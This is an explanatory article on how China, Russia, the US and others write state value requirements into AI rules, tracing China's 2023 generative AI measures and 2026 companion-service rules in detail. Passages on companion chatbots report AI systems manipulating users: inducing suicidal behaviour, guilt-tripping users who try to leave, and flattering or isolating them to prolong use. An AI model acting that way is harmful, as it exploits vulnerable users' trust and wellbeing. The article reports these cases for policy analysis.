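# How governments write required values into rules for AI content and services

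## What a state value requirement is

A state value requirement is a government rule that names values an AI system, its data or its output must express, respect or not contradict. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and YandexGPT about history, politics and how to live. The answers depend partly on the developers' choices, such as which texts to train the chatbots on and which subjects to avoid, and several governments now regulate those choices through state value requirements.

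Governments disagree about which values to name and how much to require. China requires AI services to uphold the core socialist values, twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko holds that AI models must fully correspond to Russian law and to traditional spiritual and moral values (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) states that the US federal government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The European Union ties AI to fundamental rights. Some US states regulate how companion chatbots treat their users, but not the opinions the chatbots express. Critics of value requirements hold that governments should not prescribe viewpoints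 at all.

### Content bans and duties of procedure

A ban on illegal content resembles a state value requirement and often appears in the same article, but it describes the material it forbids. The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) forbids anyone to use a network to incite separatism, spread pornography or violate privacy, among other things. An official applying such a ban may face borderline cases but never has to decide whether a paragraph is in keeping with patriotism.

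Under a value requirement, officials judge an output against the value itself, and someone still has to work out which sentences fit. Every ban serves some value, as a ban on inciting ethnic hatred does, but officials don't usually judge outputs directly against that value. By this test, a Russian film law is a value requirement even though it takes the form of a ban, because it prohibits distributing works that "discredit" traditional values or promote their rejection, as Bondarev explains in *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content* (2026).

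Chinese drafters have drawn the boundary between requiring values and banning content in different ways. The *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, which cover online content generally, list material "carrying forward socialist core values" and illegal material in separate articles. China's 2023 Generative AI Measures, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), put the duty to uphold the values and the list of prohibited content in a single numbered item. The national standard GB/T 45654, or State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), goes furthest in merging the two. Its entry for content that violates the core socialist values lists eight items, including obscenity, incitement to subversion and promotion of terrorism, but none of them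 names any of the twelve values, so the value requirement has more or less become a content ban again.

The verb in a requirement also affects which content complies. The April 2023 draft of the Generative AI Measures said that AI content "should embody core socialist values", Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). A noodle recipe, which neither embodies nor contradicts any political value, arguably fails a duty to express values but meets a duty not to contradict them.

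A duty of procedure is easier to distinguish from a state value requirement, because a provider can meet it whatever the chatbot says. China's 2026 Human-like Interaction Measures cover services that simulate a person for continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists duties to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), uses the distinction between values and procedure to argue that New York and California treat AI as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user's judgement and step in only at extremes such as suicide, while China writes values into the design. That is a fair description of emphasis, though the Chinese measures also contain many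 procedural duties.

### How companies build and run a language model service

A developer first pre-trains a model on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it can predict the next fragment of a word well. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, because it will continue any text in any direction. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, or on people's ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning shapes the model's tone, its refusals and much of what users take for its opinions.

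Once the service is running, the company puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, before whatever the user types. An output filter, usually a keyword list or a second model that sorts text into categories, checks the answer and can block it. The user sees only the interface, which is the app or web page with its labels, warnings and age checks.

A company can change some of these stages much faster than others. It can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas repeating the pre-training of a large model can take months. The stages also differ in what they can achieve. For example, a filter can block a bad answer but can't produce a good one to replace it.

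Often no single company controls all of this, so a rule has to settle who is responsible. The provider is the organisation that offers the service to users and carries the legal duties for it. The 2023 Measures define providers to include even a company that only lets other firms' software connect to its model, and they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. American agencies face this problem as buyers. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, notes that agencies commonly buy access through resellers, and that what they can learn about a model then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller can add a system prompt and a filter but was not involved in the model's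 pre-training.

### Where a rule can attach a value

Governments have used, or could use, eight places.

The mildest state value requirement is the purpose clause, an opening article that gives the reasons for a rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), which regulate AI-generated and AI-altered media, list promoting the core socialist values among their aims. A regulator cannot demand anything under such a clause alone, but it can use the clause to interpret later articles.

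A general duty is much stronger than a purpose clause. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures obliges everyone who provides or uses generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values, although the Measures' purpose clause names no values. The duty applies to every stage of building and running a model, and a regulator can demand a correction without identifying a forbidden sentence. But the duty is vague, so a provider cannot know beforehand when it has done enough.

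When a regulator lists banned output, it identifies particular answers that the provider must prevent. Article 8 of the 2026 Measures, for example, bans content that violates core socialist values, separatism, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that deny its achievements or belittle its heroes.

Article 11 of the same Measures requires training data to comply with the values. A regulator can therefore object to the data even if the model has never given an objectionable answer. Under a related check in GB/T 45654, a provider may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the standard's eight items on core socialist values.

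Design goals are the aims a company sets for its product. The 2026 Measures forbid providers from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. These bans are closer to user protection than to a national creed, but a government could write any value into a rule about design goals. Such a rule would let a regulator ask for planning documents as well as transcripts.

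Tests before launch let a regulator demand evidence before the public sees any of a model's output. Under GB/T 45654, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so, as worded, a provider cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model whose unfiltered answers would fail.

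Russia makes its values a condition of a legal status for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, for which developers must satisfy a check against traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. The government will set the checking procedure and may reserve certain uses for models with the status. Other models stay lawful, but the state can withhold this benefit from them. *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Firm.One, notes that preserving those values is also one of the law's stated reasons for supporting such models.

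Finally, a government can put values into a purchase contract. US federal agencies must require the language models they buy to meet the Unbiased AI Principles, which are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. As the customer, the agency can request documents, insist on a fix and end the contract.

### Statutes, ministerial rules, standards, orders and memos

The same words about values have different legal force in different documents. Statutes, which legislatures pass, rank highest, and they include China's Cybersecurity Law and Russia's AI law. A statute does not always impose a strong requirement, though. Article 7 of the Cybersecurity Law has the state promote the core socialist values but places no duty on any company.

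The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers laws first, then administrative regulations, and later rules. Ministries and certain other central agencies issue these "departmental rules", which are binding, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) notes. The 2023 and 2026 Measures are both departmental rules. They bind providers directly but depend on higher law for most of their force. Under the 2023 Measures, regulators apply the penalties in existing statutes. Where those statutes provide no penalty, regulators can warn, criticise, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

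Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The Cybersecurity Law also obliges companies to meet only mandatory standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, the process by which providers report their services to the regulator. A company that needs to register therefore has an obvious reason to treat the standard as mandatory.

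The American instruments are aimed at officials. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The 2025 order expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The procurement memo, dated 11 December 2025, tells agencies how to carry out the order and lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. Either document binds a company only if it signs a federal contract. Their influence may be wider, though. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) calls the government "tech's biggest buyer" and predicts that companies will weigh their content decisions with that in mind.

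### One question under each kind of rule

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why Japan surrendered in August 1945. Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed, and official Chinese accounts stress China's long resistance. An ordinary content ban would allow any mainstream answer, and a disclosure duty would only require the provider to tell the user that a machine is answering.

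A purpose clause doesn't affect this provider, but a general duty to uphold core socialist values affects it considerably, because no answer is clearly safe. An account that credits the atomic bombs for Japan's defeat and leaves out China contains no forbidden statement, but an official could still decide that it breaches the duty. A cautious provider would probably fine-tune the model, or write a system prompt, so that it always mentions Chinese resistance.

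A list of banned output gives the provider more freedom than a required value does. The provider may let the model argue that the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion made Japan surrender, as long as it blocks banned answers, such as those that dismiss famous resistance fighters as propaganda inventions, which a regulator could class as historical nihilism. A filter might be enough to block such answers.

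A rule on training data requires the provider to check its data before it checks any answers. It would screen its histories of the war, and under GB/T 45654 it could not rely on American and Russian books alone, since a provider that uses foreign data must combine it reasonably with domestic data. A rule on design goals has little bearing on the question unless the chatbot is a companion. If the company designed a character to agree with whatever the user believes about 1945 so that the user keeps talking, that goal could itself violate the rule.

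Under GB/T 45654, a model cannot pass the tests before launch by declining to answer. Providers must keep a bank of test questions that the model should not refuse, including questions about history and heroic martyrs. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers about 1945, though a single bad answer does not fail it because the threshold is 90 percent.

In Russia, a developer could keep offering a model that belittled the Soviet role, but the model could lose its "sovereign" or "national" status, and with it state support and the uses reserved for models with that status. How an examiner would mark the model's answer depends on the government's procedure.

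An American agency that bought the chatbot would expect it to be historically accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, so the natural answer would describe the dispute. The vendor must not deliberately build in a partisan verdict unless the user asks for one or can readily find out that it is there. If an employee reports a slanted reply, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem before the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning. The agency may also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If the model had been trained to give its account of 1945 in order to pass a Chinese test, the vendor would then have to disclose that.

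## China: from Party doctrine to the 2023 generative AI rules

Chinese regulators already had most of the wording they needed when they drafted rules for chatbots in early 2023. The core socialist values had been Party doctrine since 2012 and part of the constitution since 2018. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and AI services, had spent three years writing them into rules for websites, news feeds and deepfakes.

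### The argument for naming values

The CAC explained why it made rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or goods a person sees next. It cited price discrimination, addictive design and a challenge to "the maintenance of ideological security". The explanation appears in a Chinese legal commentary from early 2022, which the American think tank CSIS translated. "Ideological security" is a Party term that treats the public's attachment to the Party's ideas as something the state must defend, much as it defends a border. On this view, a news feed with millions of readers is a security matter, whatever its owner intends.

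The commentary, which welcomes the rules, says more about social cohesion. A news app records what people read, sorts them by taste and sends them more of the same. Readers end up in an "information cocoon", where they see a narrow range of material and struggle to "form correct values". The commentary argues that these cocoons create divisions between social groups and stop people from agreeing on public questions. Its example is Toutiao, a news app that state media criticised by name. The CAC's own rules on online content have the same goal, since they encourage material that helps in "guiding the masses to reach consensus".

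Much of this argument depends on the view that no technology is free of values. The commentary's best illustration comes from food delivery, where the platforms' dispatch software pressed riders so hard that it endangered them in traffic. After a 2020 article about the riders caused a public outcry, the company Meituan changed its software to give customers a flexible delivery period instead of a fixed time. The earlier software had put speed ahead of riders' safety, even if nobody at Meituan decided that it should. If a company's software already favours something, a government that names values is replacing values that the company chose privately, often traffic or profit, with ones that it has published and that it says the whole nation shares. Xin's contrast between Chinese and American law follows the same reasoning.

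This is a good argument against the idea that a platform stays neutral by leaving its algorithm alone, but a weaker one for these twelve values in particular. An engineer can break up an information cocoon by showing people more varied material, which the algorithm rules encourage companies to do. The same rules protect delivery riders by requiring companies to respect their pay and rest. Neither remedy requires anyone to define patriotism. The case for a national list therefore rests mainly on ideological security, which will persuade only people who think the state should protect the Party's ideas.

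### The twelve values and their route into law

Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), lists the values in their official order: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication to work, honesty and friendliness. The Party treats the first four as goals for the nation, the next four as goals for society and the last four as standards for individual citizens. The Party decides what the words mean, including the several that could come from a liberal constitution. Its definition of "democracy" includes the Communist Party's leading role, and its definition of "freedom" excludes campaigning against the Party.

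Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, presented the list to the 18th Party Congress in November 2012. For the next few years the values appeared mostly in schools, on posters and in the press. The programme to write them into law began in December 2016 with joint guidance from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. In May 2018 the Central Committee issued a legislative plan that allowed five to ten years for the work.

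Lawmakers had started writing the core socialist values into law before the plan appeared. What was then Article 6 of the Cybersecurity Law of November 2016 committed the state to promoting their spread. In March 2018 the National People's Congress amended Article 24 of the constitution to declare that the state advocates them. The Congress passed the Civil Code in May 2020. Article 1 lists carrying the values forward as one of the code's purposes, using a phrase from a 2017 law on the general principles of civil law.

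None of these clauses requires companies to do anything, but regulators can cite the constitution as authority when they name the values in ministerial rules. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court also instructed judges to draw on the values when explaining certain kinds of judgment.

### Websites, feeds and deepfakes

The CAC put the core socialist values into practice in its 2019 *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, which took effect on 1 March 2020. The rules describe cultivating these values as the foundation of governing online content. They sort online material into encouraged, illegal and "adverse" content, and set a different duty for each.

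Article 5 of the CAC's 2019 rules encourages content producers to make seven kinds of material, including explanations of Xi Jinping Thought, publicity for Party policies, displays of economic success and content that promotes the core socialist values. Because this material is only encouraged, producers have no enforceable duty to promote those values. Article 6 bans eleven kinds of material, including subversion, leaked state secrets, insults against heroes and martyrs, "feudal superstitions" and rumours that disturb the economic order. Article 7 requires producers to take measures to prevent nine kinds of adverse material, such as misleading headlines, celebrity scandal, sexual innuendo and kitsch.

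Earlier rules on internet information services, reproduced by China Daily, had already banned content that opposed the constitution's fundamental principles or compromised state security. In *China's good netizens*, Lenz sees the list of encouraged content as the real change, because censors who had concentrated on removing unwelcome material were now also trying to foster material they liked.

The CAC seems to have considered a stronger rule for platforms. A September 2019 draft stated that companies using algorithms to push customised information "should build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values", according to South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. China Media Project (2020) found little substantive change between the draft and the final rules, but the final wording on this point is less direct.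 Article 11 only encourages platforms to keep to a "mainstream value orientation" and to show Article 5 material in thirteen kinds of prominent place, including home pages, hot search lists and pop-up windows. The same article forbids them to show adverse material there. Article 12 then obliges any platform with personalised recommendations to build a model that meets "the requirements" of Article 11. The text can be read either way on whether this turns the encouragement into a requirement. Regulators can penalise breaches of Article 12, but under Article 11 itself they can penalise only the display of adverse material.

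In 2021, State Council guidelines also called for online norms that conform to the core socialist values and for a clear stand against historical nihilism, The Hindu reported.

The algorithm rules of March 2022 turned what the CAC had encouraged platforms to do in 2019 into a requirement, at least on paper. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate Article 6 as saying that providers "shall uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 also requires them to present information that fits mainstream values on front pages, in hot search lists and in pop-up windows. The rules never define "mainstream". But their purpose clause names the core socialist values, and the 2019 rules had used "mainstream value orientation" to introduce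 the list of encouraged content, so a company's lawyers probably had a fair idea of what the regulator wanted.

A company might still have found the duty hard to follow. Article 11 requires it to ensure that hot search lists show suitable material, while Article 14 forbids it to control hot searches in order to influence public opinion. Presumably the CAC aimed Article 14 at paid placements and manipulation for private ends. But the company has to intervene in the list to comply with Article 11, and an official decides whether that intervention violates Article 14.

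The penalties are also uneven. Article 31 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of several duties, including the ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction, but not for breaches of the articles on mainstream values. For those, Article 32 refers regulators to other applicable laws and rules.

The algorithm rules define recommendation technology to include "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms, which gave the CAC a claim to regulate generative AI months before ChatGPT appeared. The rules also created the filing system that generative AI providers still use.

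The CAC's deep synthesis rules, which govern AI-generated and AI-altered media, took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover face swaps, cloned voices, written text and question-and-answer systems. The purpose clause names the core socialist values, but Article 4 goes further and requires providers to keep to the correct political direction, the correct guidance of public opinion and the correct value orientation. "Correct" replaces "mainstream" here, which makes it harder to read the standard as whatever most people believe.

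The rest of the deep synthesis rules is mostly procedure. Providers must verify users' real identities and review what users type in and what the system produces, using software or human staff. They must keep a database for recognising illegal and adverse content, correct false information that people spread with the service, and put a visible label on synthetic content that could mislead the public. Companies that only supply the technology must also file with the regulator, and app stores must check that the apps they carry have done so. Reviewers need a standard for checking inputs and outputs, and a vague article on correct values could have practical effects by supplying one.

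### The April 2023 draft and the final text

Three regulators signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Kawashima thinks the CAC drafted new rules because the technology had already advanced beyond what the existing ones covered. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted a final text on 23 May, and on 10 July it issued the Measures jointly with six other agencies.

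The draft's values clause was the most demanding that the CAC had yet proposed for AI. In Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation (2023) of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, Article 4(1) required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and prohibited a list of content. The Chinese verb, *tixian*, can also mean "embody". The clause applied to the content, so every answer would have had to comply. Read literally, it would have required AI systems to produce material that the 2019 rules only encouraged.

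Article 4(1) of the final rules applies to conduct, requiring those who provide or use generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values and not to generate content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The new verb, *jianchi*, carries political weight because the Party uses it for upholding its own leadership. The final text is easier to obey than the draft in one way, since a company can uphold the values even when an answer, such as a noodle recipe, expresses none of them. But it is also broader, because the duty covers the provider's whole conduct and extends to users.

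The list of banned content changed as well. The draft's list ended with content that "may upset economic order or social order", an open category that could have covered an accurate report of a bank run. The final text drops this phrase and ties the list to existing law, which Kawashima regards as more transparent and predictable. It also bans inciting subversion, whereas the draft banned content containing subversion. But it adds bans on content that endangers national interests, damages the country's image or undermines social stability.

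A smaller change affects ordinary mistakes. The draft banned "false information". The Chinese text of the final Measures bans information that is *xujia youhai*, the adjectives "false" and "harmful" with no conjunction between them. AGORA translates this as "fake and harmful", while a translation published by Lexis China has "false or harmful". A chatbot that gets a poet's birthday wrong might breach the clause under the Lexis China translation, but not under AGORA's.

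The table sets out the main changes, with article numbers in brackets.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products, and serving the public (2) | Services to the public, with an express exemption for other research and use (2) |
| Approach | Support for home-grown technology (3) | Equal weight for development and security; "tolerant and cautious" regulation (3) |
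| Values | Content must reflect them (4) | Providers and users must uphold them (4) |
| Discrimination | Prevent it in design, data and service; no discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex (4, 12) | Prevent it in design, data and service, with health as a new ground; no separate article on content (4) |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate (4) | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, given the type of service (4) |
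| Assessment and filing | Every service, before it opens to the public (6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (17) |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (7) | Take effective measures to make it more so; use lawfully sourced models as well as data (7) |
| Users' identity | Require real identity information (9) | No provision |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users (10) | Protect minors (10) |
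| Users' data | No profiling based on what users type (11) | No collection of unnecessary personal information (11) |
| Bad output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months (15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to regulators (14) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics or social virtue (19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service for illegal activity; keep records and report (14) |
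| Disclosure | Supply details of data, annotation and algorithms on demand (17) | Explain them during inspections; inspectors must keep secrets (19) |
| Services from abroad | No provision | The CAC can have other bodies act against them (20) |
| Gap-filling penalties | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines (20) | Warnings and suspension, with no fine (21) |

The final text is softer largely because it mostly requires effective measures, while the draft required results. The draft called for true content, accurate data and no repeat of a bad answer after three months, which no company could honestly promise from a model that works by prediction. A company can show that it took measures even when the model still makes mistakes. The change from requiring content that reflects the values to requiring providers to uphold them fits this pattern fairly well.

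The final Measures weakened the duty to correct content that fails to reflect the values. Under the draft, a provider had to retrain its model after any output that failed to meet the Measures' requirements, and one requirement was that content reflect the values. A bland answer about the founding of the People's Republic could therefore have required retraining within three months. Final Article 14 applies when a provider discovers illegal content, so a provider whose chatbot gives a lukewarm but lawful answer has no clear duty under that article to act.

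Some changes made the rules stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, and they must act promptly, whereas the draft gave them three months for retraining. The final text drops the real-name requirement, but Kawashima points out that the Cybersecurity Law still imposes one where it applies. Other changes removed protections for users, such as the ban on profiling. The final Chinese text also drops race (*zhongzu*) from the discrimination clause and lists only ethnicity (*minzu*), while the draft listed both. Both English translations keep "race", so readers who rely on them will miss this change.

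The values remain in a gentler form in new Article 5, which encourages the use of generative AI to produce content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". This returns to the CAC's 2019 approach of encouraging good material and banning bad material, except that a general duty to uphold the values now applies to both.

### Why the regulators retreated

Officials and outside observers give overlapping explanations, but the documentation is incomplete. The official question-and-answer text on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, begins with an instruction from Xi Jinping. At a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, Xi called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment that favours innovation, and care about risks. The text then cites false information, privacy and bias as reasons to regulate, and restates the values clause without explaining the new verb.

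Kawashima notes that the Politburo met on 28 April 2023, between the draft and the final text, and thinks this instruction very likely lay behind the changes. Kawashima also infers that AI companies and other parts of the government objected strongly. There is some direct evidence of such objections. About two weeks after the draft appeared, a vice-president of the technology company Baidu told a conference at Renmin University that the demand for accurate content conflicted with how generative AI works. The executive wanted regulators to concentrate on illegal uses in the early stages. An engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry made a similar criticism at the same event. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, also used public statements by companies and lawyers to judge what the formal comments probably contained.

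The change in signatories is further evidence of a shift from control toward growth. The CAC, whose main job is managing online opinion, issued the draft alone. The agencies that joined it in issuing the final text included the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission, all of which have reasons to want a strong AI industry. Kawashima compares the episode to Chinese competition policy, where a harsh 2021 campaign against Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan gave way to a milder approach in 2022. In both cases, Kawashima argues, officials who put control first lost ground to those who put growth first. Kawashima suggests more tentatively that the army, which wants advanced AI for its own purposes, may have sided with the officials who put growth first.

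The law firm Zhong Lun compares the draft with the final text in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, and also concludes that the final duties are more restrained and that the state wanted to encourage the industry. All this explains the softer rules on accuracy and data well, but the values clause less well, since the objections on record concern truth and accuracy. Nobody seems to have complained in public about having to reflect the core socialist values. Perhaps companies saw the same technical problem there but thought it wiser to raise it as a problem of accuracy. Kawashima counts the duty to uphold the values, which remains in the final text, among the provisions that leave the authorities ample room to control opinion.

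### What a provider has to do

A company that wants to offer a general chatbot to the public in mainland China has its first duties while it builds the model. Under Article 7 of the 2023 Generative AI Measures, its training data and any foundation model it builds on must come from lawful sources. The company must respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The core socialist values, which Article 7 doesn't name, apply to the data through the general duty in Article 4.

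The next duty concerns the people who label data, including those who write or compare answers for fine-tuning. Article 8 requires the provider to give them clear, specific and workable rules, assess the quality of their labels, check samples for accuracy and train them in legal compliance. The rules must also meet the requirements of the Measures, which include upholding the core socialist values. The provider therefore has to turn "harmony" or "patriotism" into instructions that a contractor can apply to hundreds of pairs of answers in a day. Labeling is probably where the clause in Article 4 most directly affects what a model says.

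Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration, before or around launch, from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase goes back to CAC rules from 2018. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) explains that those rules made such businesses assess their own security when they launched or expanded a service, but added no new limits on content. Kawashima gives blogs and chat services as examples and treats Article 17 as a continuation of the draft. On its face, though, the article is narrower than the draft, which required an assessment and a filing from every public service. A translation or photo-retouching tool might now be exempt, but a general chatbot that answers questions about politics and history would almost certainly still be covered.

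Article 17 refers providers to the 2022 algorithm rules for registration. Under those rules, as translated by Toner and colleagues, a provider must submit its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm and a report assessing that algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. The regulator has thirty working days to issue a filing number once the documents are complete. Registration is therefore formally a notification after launch, although practice has been stricter.

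Once the chatbot is running, Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content. The 2019 content rules distinguish producers, who make material, from platforms, which carry other people's. Article 9 prevents a chatbot company from arguing that it resembles a platform because users' questions prompt the answers. As Kawashima observes, it also brings in the duties of the 2019 rules. The provider must keep all eleven kinds of illegal material out of its answers and take measures against the nine adverse kinds, including celebrity scandal and kitsch. Article 9 thus fills a gap in Article 4, whose ban refers only to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit and so leaves out the 2019 rules, a departmental rule that ranks below both.

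Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it and to delete it. The provider must then correct the model, through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. A keyword filter alone would not meet these last two requirements. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit functions or cut off access, and it must also keep records and report the activity. Article 15 requires the provider to give users an easy-to-find channel for complaints, publish how it handles them and how long it takes, and report back on the result. Under Article 18, anyone who thinks a service breaks the rules can also complain directly to the authorities, so a user's complaint about an unpatriotic answer can lead to an official inquiry even if the company disagrees with it.

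Other duties resemble those in consumer and privacy law elsewhere. The provider must sign an agreement with registered users, state whom the service is for, protect what users type, answer requests to correct or delete personal data, and take measures to stop minors from becoming addicted to the service. It must also label generated images and video as the deep synthesis rules require. During inspections, it must explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how its algorithms work.

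The Measures exempt organisations that do not offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A bank could therefore run an internal chatbot for its staff, and a laboratory could train a model that rejects all twelve values, without breaching the Measures, though other laws would still apply. Where the state has separate rules for news, film or artistic production, those rules apply. Article 4 covers the use of generative AI as well as its provision, so ordinary users must also uphold the values, but the penalty clause in Article 21 mentions only providers.

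The Measures also cover foreign services, and Article 20 lets the CAC ask other bodies to take technical measures against those that break Chinese rules. Kawashima reasons that this article would make little sense if foreign services were already illegal, but finds that the authorities exclude them in practice. Japanese newspapers reported that officials had told Tencent and the financial technology company Ant Group to stop giving users access to ChatGPT, and that more than 100 apps related to generative AI disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store in early August 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect.

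In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a general AI law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Its Article 14 repeats the values clause of the 2023 Measures almost word for word but applies it to research and development as well as services. The proposal had no legal force, but if lawmakers had adopted it as written, the laboratory with the dissenting model would have lost its exemption.

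## China: the 2026 rules for human-like interaction services

The 2023 Generative AI Measures regulate what a chatbot writes, but they barely address what happens when a person talks to the same chatbot every night for a year. The CAC published draft rules for human-like interaction services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final text jointly with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, as Jiang reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026), and the 2026 Human-like Interaction Measures took effect on 15 July. A company that runs a virtual girlfriend app must still meet its duties under the 2023 Measures, as Latham & Watkins point out, and those duties include upholding the core socialist values.

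The new Measures again name the core socialist values, but in different places and with different verbs. They also contain a second set of values, about how people should relate to each other and to machines, that goes well beyond the Party's list of twelve.

### Why officials singled out emotional services

In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* ("How AI governance is extending, as seen in the management of human-like interaction"), Chen Zihan (陈姿含, 2026) argues that Chinese AI law has extended to relationships. Early statutes governed data, algorithms and networks, and later rules governed content. The 2026 Measures govern relationships because messages that are each lawful can add up to emotional manipulation. For example, a companion chatbot breaks no content rule by telling a lonely student that her friends don't understand her, but if it tells her so every evening for six months, she may stop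 seeing them. A regulator who inspects only finished output would miss this, so Chen wants regulators to look at how the product interacts with people and what the company built it to do.

The official case relied mostly on foreign incidents. Li Qiangzhi, of a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote a commentary that appeared alongside the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises it. Li cited American lawsuits alleging that chatbots on Character.AI had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and Italian penalties against the companion app Replika. Li worried about leaks of intimate conversations, users withdrawing from real life, and weak age checks. But Li also cited the State Council's 2025 "AI+" policy, which calls for faster development of companion AI. The government wants this industry to grow, which explains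 a good deal about the final text.

Dong Bihui (董碧辉, 2026), in *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* ("Drawing red lines for AI's human touch"), a Zhejiang Daily commentary, reports that a hospital team in Wenzhou surveyed more than 40,000 school pupils. About 13 percent of the adolescents used AI so much that it disrupted their normal lives. In another survey, by a national youth research centre, more than a fifth of students said they wanted to talk only to AI when something troubled them. The 13 percent figure covers overuse of AI in general, so it may include pupils who rely on a homework assistant.

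Zhang Ying (张颖, 2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* ("From 'functional drift' to 'cost pressure'"), cites a review of 71 news articles that described 36 mental health crises connected with chatbots, including suicides and psychiatric admissions. News coverage can show that these crises happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Xin, whose comparison of Chinese and American law appears earlier, describes how artificial intimacy puts users at risk in an interview with Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). A chatbot answers at any hour, agrees readily and never quarrels, so the user confides more in it. The more it learns, the better it can find the user's weak points and prolong the conversation. Meanwhile, the user loses the correction that friends and relatives provide by disagreeing. Xin also mentions foreign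 research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to leave.

### Continuing emotional interaction

The draft covered any AI product or service for the public in mainland China that simulated human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people. That could have included almost any friendly chatbot. Jia and Long (贾维恒, 龙继伟, 2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* ("A quick review of the draft"), said that "emotional interaction" might need further definition. Geopolitechs could not tell whether the draft covered ordinary text chatbots or tutors for spoken English. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could impose significant new compliance burdens on companies that make companions and chatbots.

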